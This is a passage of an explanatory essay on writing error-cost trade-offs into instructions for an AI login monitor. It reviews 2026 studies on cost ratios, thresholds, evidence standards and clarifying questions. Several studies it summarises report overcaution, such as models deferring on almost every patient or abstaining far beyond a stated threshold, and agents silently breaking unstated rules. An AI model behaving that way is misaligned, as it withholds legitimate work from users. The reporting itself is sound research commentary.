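For the login monitor, the mix of reviewed cases also matters. Suppose the manager investigates all 10 takeovers from one month but only 200 of the 9,990 ordinary logins. Each ordinary login in her sample represents about 50 in the full month. With a cost ratio of 100, she should count each miss as 100 and each false alarm in the sample as 50. If she counted each false alarm as 1, the fitted threshold would be far too low, and the agent would send her far too many alerts. Even with the correct weights, one unusual case among only 10 takeovers could shift the threshold considerably.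 She should refit it as she investigates more logins and whenever the developer updates the model.

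## Writing the trade-off into the instruction

If the office manager has no reviewed logins, she cannot fit a threshold outside the model, so her instruction has to tell the agent how to weigh missed takeovers against false alarms. She can state how much worse one error is than the other, set a probability threshold, an evidence standard or a limit on alerts, or give worked examples. Suppose she thinks a missed takeover is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. In the earlier month of 10,000 logins and 10 takeovers, that ratio corresponds to a probability threshold of about 1 per cent, an evidence standard that 1.6 per cent of ordinary logins would meet, or a limit of about five alerts a day. An agent that followed any of these perfectly would send her nearly the same alerts.

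The results diverge when the base rate changes. If takeovers became ten times rarer and the agent knew it, the cost ratio and the probability threshold would both cut false alarms from 157 a month to about 5. The evidence standard and the daily limit would not adjust, just as the cap and the budget described earlier would not. The forms also require different abilities from the agent.

### A cost ratio in plain words

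> Missing a takeover is 100 times as bad as alerting me about an ordinary login. Correct decisions do no harm. For each login, either alert me or stay quiet, whichever has the lower expected harm.

To follow this instruction, the agent must estimate the probability of a takeover, calculate the expected loss from each choice and act on the result. A template in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) has the same structure. It makes one error 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as the other, which corresponds to thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33 per cent, and it assigns no loss to correct decisions. Without that last condition, it might be unclear whether "100 times" includes the damage that a takeover does even when someone catches it.

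Small changes in phrasing can make a model misapply the ratio. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) described 768 patients to four open models and asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was high or low. They told the models, in three different phrasings, that a miss was up to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or the reverse. A model should lean towards "high" when a miss goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and towards "low" when the ratio is reversed and raised by the same amount. The researchers call this the mirror test.

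Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed. These were the two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, with the original phrasing, which compared "the cost of a false negative" with "the cost of a false positive". Both failed when the prompt instead said a miss was N times "as costly" or N "fold more serious". In eight of the ten failures, the models responded mainly to the size of the number, regardless of which error it described. With one phrasing, Qwen-2.5-32B moved towards "low" when the prompt described misses as increasingly serious.

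These models are old and answered without reasoning. In the emergency triage study, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, several newer models with reasoning followed stated ratios closely. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that stated penalties barely changed the decisions of a set of models that included GPT-5-mini, which had done well on triage. The models could answer or skip exam questions, gaining one point for a correct answer and losing 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong one. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 per cent sure. The models answered almost everything at every penalty, and adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

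The difference may arise because "yes" and "no" both complete a triage task, while skipping a question leaves it undone. If so, a login agent may apply a cost ratio well when choosing between alerting and staying quiet, but poorly when it can also refer the login to someone else.

### Adding a cost for deferral

In the May 2026 diagnosis study described earlier, Yamin, Tang and colleagues gave models a choice of this kind. The heart disease cases came from hospital records and the diabetes cases from a US health survey, while clinicians specified the probability models behind the childhood fever and infant crying cases. The researchers first estimated the penalties each model placed by default on a miss, a false diagnosis and a deferral. They then stated penalties for all three in the prompt and estimated each model's penalties again from its new decisions.

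The stated costs usually moved decisions in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. A response counted as on target if it covered 80 to 120 per cent of the distance from the default ratio to the stated one on a logarithmic scale. For a login agent with a default ratio of 10 and a stated ratio of 100, anything from about 63 to 158 would qualify.

GPT-5 with high reasoning was on target most often, though it moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 per cent of settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 stopped short most often and moved in the wrong direction in 25 per cent of settings. Llama 4 Scout overshot most often, and DeepSeek-R1 moved in the wrong direction most often. The models moved in the wrong direction more often for the ratio of misses to false alarms than for the ratio of deferrals to false alarms.

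The researchers also predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if it adopted the stated costs exactly. These predictions correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvements. When the researchers instead based the predictions on the costs each model had adopted, the correlation rose to 0.91. So the models fell short mostly because they adopted the wrong costs, and less because their decisions had become erratic.

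When the prompt stated no costs, some models deferred on almost every patient, though they deferred less once the prompt included a probability. The default prompt asked whether the model could make a decision but attached no cost to answering "no", and the estimated cost of deferral in these settings was close to zero.

The exam models in Wang, Zhou and colleagues' study almost never held back, whereas these models sometimes did little else, so the manager cannot assume that her agent will refer a sensible number of logins. If it can lock accounts, she should state all three costs from the earlier example:

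> Locking out an employee by mistake costs 20, missing a takeover costs 500, and asking a colleague to check a login costs 4. For each login, lock the account, stay quiet or ask for a check, whichever has the lowest expected cost.

If the agent asked for a check on every login, the manager would know that it was ignoring the cost of a check.

### A probability threshold

> Estimate the probability that an outsider is using the account. If it is 1 per cent or more, reply "alert". Otherwise, reply "quiet".

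This form saves the agent from calculating expected costs, but it still has to estimate a small probability and compare it with the threshold. An agent that estimates probabilities only in round figures such as 5 or 10 per cent cannot distinguish a login at 0.5 per cent from one at 2 per cent.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) lists three requirements for a model to follow a threshold when deciding whether to answer a question. Abstaining must be an available reply, the model must apply the threshold to a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and use it. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models from different stages of training on short factual questions. The prompt told them to abstain if their probability of being correct was below the threshold.

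At a threshold of 75 per cent, the models abstained on an average of 20 per cent of questions. Moon then added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", and the average rose to 91 per cent. This rise does not show that the models were following the threshold. With the new line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent should have produced more abstentions, but the average fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models already abstained on 93 per cent of questions at the lower threshold, which left little room for an increase. However, abstentions also rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that abstained on only 38 to 66 per cent.

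The wording around the number had a much larger effect. At the same 75 per cent threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35 and 10 per cent. A sentence that permitted abstention without giving a threshold produced a rate of 55 per cent. Even when the prompt supplied the probability that an answer was correct, most of the models barely responded to changes in the threshold.

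Larger models do better, but their responses also depend on the phrasing. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and confidence thresholds for answering, from 0 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but according to Moon it still abstained on 47 per cent of questions when the threshold was 10 per cent. With four options, the most likely answer is at least 25 per cent probable, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered every question.

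The same prompt hardly worked for Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on less than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80 per cent of questions at a threshold of 100 per cent. So if the manager's agent ignores her threshold, she could try a few rewordings before concluding that it can't follow one.

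If rewording fails, she can go back to having a program apply the threshold. In Moon's experiment, the share of questions answered fell from 46 to 17 to 4 per cent as an external threshold rose from 50 to 75 to 90 per cent. But when Moon fitted the probabilities on one set of questions and applied a 75 per cent threshold to a different set, the results were worse than with the "I abstain" line. Another option is training, which Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues used to teach small models to apply stated costs.

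### An evidence standard

> Alert me only if a login looks more suspicious than at least 984 in 1,000 ordinary logins. Account for how many features of the login you checked.

An evidence standard expresses the earlier cap on false alarms in words and works much like a significance level in statistics. To apply it, the agent must know what ordinary logins look like, including the odd ones, and allow for the number of features it checks. If it examines 20 unrelated features and alerts when any one of them falls in the most unusual 5 per cent of values for ordinary logins, it will flag about 64 per cent of ordinary logins.

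*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, November 2026) tested how an evidence standard changes the conclusions of research agents. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight series that might help predict them. It could run code and try different forecasting models, then had to say whether its own model would forecast better than the average of all past returns. In 110 samples, none of the series had any real connection with the returns. In 80 others, one series had a weak effect, explaining 1 per cent of their variation.

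The original instructions left each agent to decide how much evidence it needed. Liu then added one sentence telling the agent to claim success only if it would reject "no out-of-sample predictability" at the 5 per cent significance level, accounting for every specification it had evaluated. The table shows how often the agents claimed success, which counts as a false positive in samples with no effect and a detection in samples with one.

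| Agent | False positives without the sentence | False positives with it | Detections without the sentence | Detections with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

In the samples with no effect, 100 conclusions changed from success to something else and none changed the other way. It is less certain whether the sentence keeps false positives to 5 per cent, because with this number of samples Opus's true rate could be as high as 8 per cent.

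The sentence also reduced detections of real effects, because a weak effect is hard to distinguish from chance. The best of eight useless series often looks somewhat predictive, and a series with a real but weak effect may look no better, so an agent that demands stronger evidence rejects both.

The size of the loss varied by agent. Liu compared the agents with a conventional statistical test that checked all eight series and the recent average return, corrected for the number of checks. When the test had about the same false-positive rate as Opus, it detected about 39 per cent of the real effects, so Opus's 45 per cent was reasonable for such a strict standard. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the test still detected about 25 per cent, more than Sol or Terra. Those two may have applied a much stricter standard than the sentence required, or they may have become worse at telling real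 effects from chance.

Applying a rule outside the agents did not avoid the loss either. When Liu tested the agents' forecasts on later data the agents had not seen, the test kept false positives to 5 per cent or less but detected only 25 to 28 per cent of the real effects.

The manager should not copy the figure of 5 per cent into her login instruction. With nearly 10,000 ordinary logins a month, that standard would allow about 500 false alarms. It would catch about six of the ten takeovers in her example, so an alert would have about a 1 in 80 chance of being real, not a 95 per cent chance.

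### A limit on alerts

> At the end of each day, rank all the day's logins by how likely they are to be takeovers. Send me the top five, or fewer if some of those have nothing suspicious about them. Also send me any other login that is more likely than not to be a takeover.

The agent doesn't need accurate probabilities to choose the top five, but it must compare logins. It therefore needs to see the whole day's list or keep a record of its earlier scores. Without such a record, an agent that examines each login in a separate conversation has no count of the alerts it has already sent. If the manager needs alerts immediately, a program can apply a score threshold that would have produced about five alerts a day in the past.

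She could limit the misses instead. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) applies a threshold to a fixed model's scores and considers the false omission rate, which is the share of dismissed cases that were real events. This can be useful to someone discarding documents that might contain evidence. For the login agent, a limit of 1 per cent would achieve nothing, because only 0.1 per cent of logins are takeovers and an agent that never raised an alert would stay within the limit.

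### Worked borderline examples

> Alert me if a salesperson's account logs in from a new laptop in another city and there is no trip on the calendar. If the login comes from their usual laptop instead, don't alert me. Both cases are close to the threshold. For any other login, alert me if a takeover is at least as likely as in the first case.

The agent must estimate how likely a takeover is in each example and apply the same standard to logins that look quite different. If it checks only whether the laptop is new, it will report every replacement computer and miss an intruder who has stolen an old one.

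The examples also have to be close to the manager's threshold. Suppose she tells the agent to flag a login with a 90 per cent chance of being a takeover and ignore one with a 0.01 per cent chance. Those decisions fit any cost ratio from about 0.1 to 9,999. Flagging a login at 2 per cent and ignoring one at 0.5 per cent narrows the range to between 49 and 199. Both of these logins will look fairly harmless, so the manager may find it strange to ask for an alert about either.

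Examples can partly correct for an agent whose probabilities are all too high. An agent that puts the new laptop at 10 per cent, when the true figure is 2 per cent, will learn to alert at about 10 per cent on its own scale. With a written threshold of 1 per cent, it would send far too many alerts. The examples correct the error only if the agent overestimates the probabilities for other logins by a similar amount.

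### "Careful" and "balanced"

If the manager tells the agent to be careful and trusts it to find a reasonable threshold, the agent may settle on one that nobody could have predicted from the wording. Kumaran and colleagues used a prompt of this kind before they tried numerical thresholds. They told the models to "be very careful", warned that some questions might have no correct answer, and added that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 57 per cent of questions and behaved as though it needed to be about 77 per cent confident before answering, although the prompt didn't mention that figure. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4 per cent.

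Telling a login monitor to be "careful" or "balanced" is as ambiguous as telling it to "err on the side of caution". If "balanced" means that a missed takeover and a false alarm are equally bad, the agent in the earlier example will miss nearly every takeover. If it means that the agent should have the same error rate on takeovers as on ordinary logins, the agent will send more than 1,500 false alarms a month.

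Asking the agent to put numbers on the trade-off doesn't solve the problem. Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked each model how bad a miss, a false diagnosis and a deferral are relative to one another, first for the condition in general and then for a particular patient. They combined these weights with the model's own probabilities to work out which decision it should have made. The table shows how often the model's actual decision matched that one, and how often it matched the decision implied by weights estimated from the model's behaviour.

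| Model | Its own account, in general | Its own account, for the patient | Costs estimated from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's own account matched fewer decisions than picking one of the three actions at random, which would match a third on average. On the diabetes cases, the account matched none. The models often exaggerated how much worse they considered a miss than a false diagnosis.

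The comparison somewhat favours the estimated costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. For Llama, the estimated costs were barely better than its own account for the patient. The question also asked what the costs should be, not which costs the model thought it was using, so a model could sincerely recommend one policy and follow another. Either way, the manager still has to work out an agent's threshold from its decisions, even if it promises to be careful or balanced, or says that it treats a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

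### What to check after changing the wording

Any edit can move the threshold, even one that has nothing to do with errors. In one of Moon's experiments, a model had learned to answer only 1 per cent of questions at a threshold of 75 per cent. When Moon added a request to keep replies to a few words, it answered more than 93 per cent. Background information can also move the threshold. In a separate experiment, Liu told the research agents either that earlier research had found a real signal or that a real signal was very unlikely. Opus claimed success in 61 per cent of samples with the encouraging sentence and 32 per cent with the discouraging one, and Terra in 87 and 34 per cent. Some change is reasonable, since the sentences give evidence about the base rate. But a manager who adds "we have had a few break-ins lately" should expect more alerts, even if she only meant to explain why she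 was asking.

After each change, she should run the old and new wording on the same set of past logins, including some known takeovers, and check the following:

1. **False alarms and misses.** If she had looked only at false positives, Sol's results with the 5 per cent sentence would have seemed perfect.
2. **The implied threshold.** She can estimate it again from the agent's probabilities and decisions, using the procedure described earlier.
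3. **The response to a different number.** Raising the cost of a miss from 100 to 1,000 should produce more alerts, and making false alarms the worse error should produce fewer. No login that the agent flags at a strict threshold should go unflagged at a looser one.
4. **Referrals.** A drop in false alarms may only mean that the agent now sends the same doubtful logins to a colleague.

She should also run each wording more than once. When Liu repeated runs with the same data and instructions, two runs of the same agent reached different conclusions 12 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the agent. The old wording should be rerun too, because a developer can update a model without changing its name. Liu therefore reran Sol and Terra without the 5 per cent sentence alongside the runs that included it. Their false-positive rates without it had changed only slightly, from 16 to 20 per cent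 for Sol and from 44 to 41 per cent for Terra, so a change in the models could not explain the much larger drop when the sentence was included.

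## Deciding when the agent should ask what was meant

If the manager's instruction gives no cost ratio, threshold or limit, the agent can ask her what she wants, proceed on a stated assumption, proceed without mentioning the gap, or use a cautious default. The choice matters most when the job runs unattended for weeks, such as when the manager sets up the agent and then goes on leave for a month.

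Carrying on without asking takes none of her time, and it does no harm if every reasonable reading of the instruction would produce the same alerts. If different readings would produce different alerts, the agent repeats any mistake across 10,000 logins, and people may not notice if it sends too few alerts.

A stated assumption, such as "I am treating a missed takeover as 100 times as bad as a false alarm", takes seconds to read, and the agent can keep working in the meantime. It helps only if she reads it and understands what it implies, so putting it in a log file that nobody opens is no better than leaving it unstated.

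A cautious default is one the user can easily reverse. The agent could send alerts without locking any accounts, and record a probability for every login so that she can apply a different threshold later. The agent would still need to know when to send an alert, since a "cautious" threshold could be low or high.

Asking is the only one of the four options that lets the agent find out what she wants. Her answer also covers every later login, whereas deferral settles only one. But somebody has to be there to answer, so the agent should check its instructions for gaps on Friday, before she leaves.

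### The value of one question

Suppose the agent thinks her cost ratio is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000. In the earlier month of 10,000 logins and 10 takeovers, the cost of a threshold, measured in false alarms, is

false alarms + R × missed takeovers

where R is the cost ratio. By the earlier table, if she answers "100", the agent raises 157 false alarms and misses 5.6 takeovers, for a cost of 717. If she answers "1,000", it raises 1,586 and misses about 1.6, for a cost of about 3,171. The two answers are equally likely, so the average cost with an answer is

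(717.2 + 3,171.5) / 2 = 1,944.4

Without an answer, the agent has to use one threshold for both possibilities. R only multiplies the number of misses, so the average cost of any threshold is its cost at the average ratio, 550. The best single threshold is therefore

x = 1 + ½ ln(999 / 550) = 1.30

At this threshold the agent raises about 970 false alarms and misses 2.41 takeovers, for an average cost of 2,297.8. The answer is worth the difference:

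2,297.8 − 1,944.4 = 353.4

Decision theorists use the term "expected value of perfect information" for how much the agent can expect to gain by learning what the manager meant before it acts. If each false alarm takes two minutes, that gain is nearly 12 hours a month. The agent should therefore ask, even if the question takes the manager five minutes.

The compromise threshold is wrong whichever ratio she has in mind. If her ratio is 100, it costs 494 more than the right threshold, mostly because of needless alerts. If her ratio is 1,000, it costs 213 more, because the agent misses takeovers that she would have accepted more alerts to catch.

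### When a question isn't worth asking

An answer has little value if it would barely move the threshold. If the agent were unsure only whether the ratio was 90 or 110, knowing would save about one false alarm a month. But an answer can be valuable even to a fairly confident agent if the possibilities are far apart. An agent that thought the ratio was 95 per cent likely to be 100 and 5 per cent likely to be 1,000 would save about 112 false alarms a month by asking.

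The value of asking also depends on the length of the job. For one day of logins, the answer in the original example is worth about 12 false alarms, or 24 minutes. For a single login, it is worth about four seconds, less time than it takes to read the question.

The answer is also useless if it can't change what the agent does. If the manager's colleagues can read only five alerts a day, the agent should send them the five most suspicious logins whether she says 100 or 1,000.

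If she has already left, the agent can send the question and keep working at the compromise threshold. Each day of waiting then does extra harm equivalent to about 12 false alarms, compared with knowing the answer. Stopping work until she replies would be much worse, because the agent would miss all 10 takeovers. The average harm would be equivalent to 5,500 false alarms a month, or about 107 a day more than under the compromise.

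### Whether models notice that a cost is missing

An agent can't ask about a gap it hasn't noticed. Yamin and colleagues tested this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, the October 2026 study whose threshold rule appeared earlier. They turned rows from 20 public datasets into 200 short cases on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures. They presented each decision in eight ways, including as an insurance purchase, a bet and a bare ratio of costs.

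In half of the items, an irrelevant sentence replaced one or both error costs. One machine-failure case gave the price of protection but replaced the cost of an uninsured failure with a remark that going uninsured "adds 4 forms to the case file". The model had to state a probability and choose among four options: the false-alarm cost was missing, the miss cost was missing, both were missing, or it had enough information to decide.

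When the six models answered directly, they were right on only 11 to 43 per cent of items. Always saying they had enough information would have been right on about half. Asking the models to reason first, or showing them a worked example, helped the larger ones more, but none got above 87 per cent.

Supplying both costs didn't guarantee a sensible decision either. As noted earlier, between a quarter and a half of the models' direct decisions contradicted the probability the model gave in the same answer, and the larger models did little better than the smaller ones.

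The researchers then fine-tuned the models. For each training case, they averaged five probabilities the model had given before seeing any costs, and worked out which action that average and the stated costs required. They trained the model to give both the average and the action. This teaches a model to act consistently on its own estimate without making the estimate more accurate.

The training carried over well to new subjects. For five of the six models trained to give direct answers, the error rate on subjects left out of training was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar ones. The training carried over less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When training left out a whole class of presentations, such as bets and trades, 16 to 43 per cent of decisions still contradicted the stated probability.

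Fine-tuning on items with missing costs raised the share of gaps the models correctly identified to 85 per cent for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93 per cent for the others. But when both costs were present, these models chose the wrong action, given the probability they had stated, 12 to 27 per cent of the time. Learning to spot gaps and make decisions in one short answer seems to have made the decisions worse.

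The researchers therefore split the work between two fine-tuned models. The first checks whether both costs are present. If either is missing, it reports what is missing and makes no decision. Otherwise, it passes the case to the second model, which reasons through the costs and chooses an action. The next table shows the share of items on which a system correctly judged whether both costs were present and, if they were, made the right decision.

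| System | Correct on the whole item |
|---|---|
| Original models, direct answer | 30% or less |
| One fine-tuned model, direct answer | 78–94% |
| Two fine-tuned models in sequence | 88–99% for five of the six |

For the sixth, the smallest Gemma model, the two-part system came within two points of the single model.

These results come from small models choosing between two actions in cases written from tables. The prompt also listed the possible gaps, which an instruction like "flag suspicious logins" does not. The irrelevant sentences came from a small set of templates, most of which also appeared in training, so the fine-tuned models may partly have learned to recognise the templates. The models only named the missing cost, and Yamin and colleagues leave teaching them to obtain it for later work.

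### Which gaps agents ask about

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of gap by adapting 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. They wrote each task in full and in six incomplete versions, each with the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. Context includes details such as which file to use, and constraints cover what the agent may do or access. They ran five models in each of four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools), for 20,160 runs in total.

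A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task and kept to all its constraints, including any the researchers had removed from the instructions. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate the effect of answering them, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked something with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task.

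| Instruction | Finished the task | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

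Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing. When constraints were missing, agents finished as often as with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule the agent hadn't been told. The estimated gain is only 3.2 points because agents seldom asked. If the runs with questions were on tasks of average difficulty, that gain implies agents asked in about 4 per cent of runs.

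The estimates are generous in assuming that a single question would restore everything the researchers had removed. They also depend heavily on the harness, which affected the rate of questions more than the model did. Agents using the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6 per cent of incomplete runs on average, while the averages for the other three harnesses ranged from 8.5 to 10.7 per cent.

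A missing cost ratio is more like a missing constraint than a missing goal. An agent without a cost ratio can still sort all 10,000 logins and report that it has finished, whereas an agent without the login records would soon get stuck and have a reason to ask for them.

An instruction's wording may also affect whether an agent notices that information is missing. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks in three existing benchmarks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user about them. When the researchers replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made confident but wrong assumptions. Deleting the detail outright may make its absence easier to notice. The word "suspicious" could likewise make a missing definition harder to notice, because it gives the agent something to interpret in place of the definition.

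### Making questions seem costly

Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking the user a question: it interrupts them, holds up the work until they reply, and erodes their confidence if it happens too often. To see how agents respond to these drawbacks, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 incomplete tool-use tasks, three times each, and added different notes about the user to its instructions. One note described a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting to answer. Another described someone busy with other work but available. A third described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only if it would otherwise get a fact wrong.

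Without the tool for asking questions, the model met an average of 39.3 per cent of the checks on each task. The table shows how much the tool added.

| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in checks met, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Available but working | 241 | 23.8 |
| Supervisor waiting | 266 | 25.6 |

The model asked the executive less than half as many questions as the supervisor and kept about two-thirds of the gain. With no note, it asked 62 more questions than with the executive and gained 6.6 points. With the supervisor, it asked another 80 questions but gained only 2.3 more points. The model was also fairly good at choosing which questions to drop. With the supervisor, it asked about one question per run on tasks it could not complete without the missing detail. With the executive, it asked about one question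 in every five runs on tasks where it could work the detail out.

So the manager can partly control how often the agent asks by including a sentence about her availability. This control is crude, because "very busy" doesn't specify how valuable an answer must be to justify interrupting her. The results come from one set of tasks and one model, which newer Claude models have since replaced.

Without such notes, models differed widely in how often they asked questions. On the same tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97 per cent of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50 per cent. On a set of software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of runs and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Questions helped on most tasks but seldom made up entirely for the missing information. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47 per cent of the tool-use tasks at least once in three tries without questions, 78 per cent with them, and 100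 per cent with the full instructions.

### Asking, assuming and not noticing

Agents that search the web and write long reports have a similar problem, because a single misunderstanding at the start can waste the whole search. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first looked at how three junior researchers reworded questions after getting unsatisfactory reports. The original questions most often lacked scope (such as a time or place), precise terms or preferences about the answer. The team then removed these details from questions in three benchmarks and ran three research agents on the edited questions.

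They sorted the responses into those that asked the user something, those that stated an assumption and went ahead, and those that showed no sign of noticing a gap. The table covers the questions that had every applicable detail removed, and each range spans the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
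| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

The reports covered much less of what the original question called for. On one benchmark, DR Tulu's average score fell from 0.79 to 0.29. Yet cited sources supported the claims about as often as before, so a reader who checked the references would find little wrong. Similarly, each login alert might describe the login accurately but be about something the manager doesn't care about.

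For three of the four kinds of incomplete question, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed anything missing. In one case, the team replaced the name of a particular fungus with "a fungus". DR Tulu said it would cover two kinds of fungal structure, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

This doesn't mean stating assumptions makes reports worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is severe, and that the gaps they overlook may be ones they can fill by guessing. The study also scored only the first report, so users had no chance to read the stated assumptions and correct them, which is the main benefit of stating them. On a login monitor that runs for weeks, a correction on the first day would fix nearly all the later alerts.

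### Training an agent to ask

Prompting alone may not teach an agent when to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports experiments with a small model on PACIFIC, a set of queries about financial tables. An ambiguous query might ask for a company's losses without giving the year, when the table covers two. One prompt made the model ask for clarification on every query. Another let it choose, and it asked about 41 per cent of clear queries but only 33 per cent of ambiguous ones.

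Their method, CIGAsk, trains the model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries many responses and gets rewards for good ones. Besides rewarding a correct final answer, it rewards useful questions. After each reply from a simulated user, a second copy of the model, which stays fixed during training, scores how likely the correct answer y is with and without that reply:

information gain = log P(y | with the reply) − log P(y | without the reply)

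A question that gets the user to state the missing year makes the correct answer much more likely and receives a high reward, while "Can you tell me more?" receives little if the reply adds nothing.

The information-gain reward applies only when the model asks a question, so the researchers added a second reward for deciding correctly whether to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for failing to. It loses 0.3 for asking about a clear query and gets 0 for answering one directly.

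This second reward sets a threshold for asking. Failing to ask about an ambiguous query earns 0.6 less than asking would, and asking a needless question earns 0.3 less than not asking. By the earlier formula, to maximize this reward alone, the model should ask when the probability of ambiguity is at least 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or one third. A developer could raise the penalty for needless questions if users were busy.

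After training, the 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87 per cent of ambiguous queries and 26 per cent of clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 for similarity to the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version trained on examples but without these rewards never asked anything and scored 0.581. When the researchers removed the reward for deciding to ask, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous queries, and when they removed the information gain, its answers after a question became less accurate.

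Asking about 26 per cent of clear queries is still a nuisance, because most queries are clear. If 16 per cent of the test queries were ambiguous, as in the dataset overall, about six in ten of the model's questions were unnecessary. Each training example also needs a correct answer and a label showing whether the example is ambiguous. For missing costs, developers could produce these labels by removing costs from complete cases, as Yamin and colleagues did.

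### Questions the manager can answer

One objection to having agents ask is that questions burden the user, and more of them don't always help. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, paired five agents with separate models that could ask questions during retail and airline customer-service tasks. Without questions, the agents completed 23.6 per cent of tasks on average. With an untrained questioner, which asked 2.6 times per task, they completed 23.0 per cent. With a smaller model trained using an information-gain reward, which asked 1.2 times per task, they completed 27.3 per cent. When the researchers varied the limit on questions for one agent, success peaked at a moderate limit and then levelled off or fell. They suggest that needless exchanges fill the agent's context with distractions.

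The objection has more force when the user doesn't know the answer. The manager has probably never thought about how many false alarms a missed takeover is worth. Suppose her ratio really is 100 or 1,000, but she names the right one only three times in four. If the agent allowed for her errors, asking would still reduce its average loss, but only by the equivalent of about 75 false alarms a month, down from 353. If it took her at her word, its average loss would be equivalent to about 2,396 false alarms a month, which is worse than the 2,298 it would get by using the compromise threshold without asking. This is mainly because it would sometimes use a ratio of 100 when the real one was 1,000.

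The usual reply is that people can judge a concrete case more easily than they can produce a number. The closest support comes from Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), who studied questions about incomplete bug reports. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the missing detail. Answerable questions tended to concern things a user could observe, such as the web address in an error message, while unanswerable ones often asked about the program's internal workings.

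The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask questions that were both relevant and answerable. A coding agent fixed as many faults with this model's help as with GPT-5's, and the smaller model asked fewer questions, averaging 3.0 per fault to GPT-5's 5.1. The users in these experiments were simulated, though, and the researchers didn't compare questions about borderline cases with requests for a number. It is plausible but untested that managers would answer questions about borderline cases more reliably.

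For the login monitor, a borderline case has to fall between the thresholds for the two possible ratios, which are about 0.1 and 1 per cent. The agent could ask:

> An employee logs in from a new phone in her home city. About 3 in 1,000 logins like this are takeovers. Do you want alerts about logins this suspicious? There would be about 600 a month.

A "yes" implies a ratio of at least 332 and a "no" implies a lower one, so her answer distinguishes a ratio of 1,000 from one of 100. The agent should include the probability because her answer would otherwise depend on her own guess at it. If she said no because she assumed that everyone buys new phones, the agent would learn nothing about how she weighs the errors.

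If 3 in 1,000 means little to her, the agent could offer a choice between about 160 alerts a month that catch four takeovers in ten and about 1,600 that catch eight in ten. She knows how many alerts her colleagues can read, so this may be the easiest version of the question for her to answer. But to estimate these figures well, the agent needs a fair idea of how common takeovers are and how well its scores separate them from ordinary logins. On its first Friday it may know neither, and it would have to present the figures as rough guesses.

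## Testing the threshold before and during use

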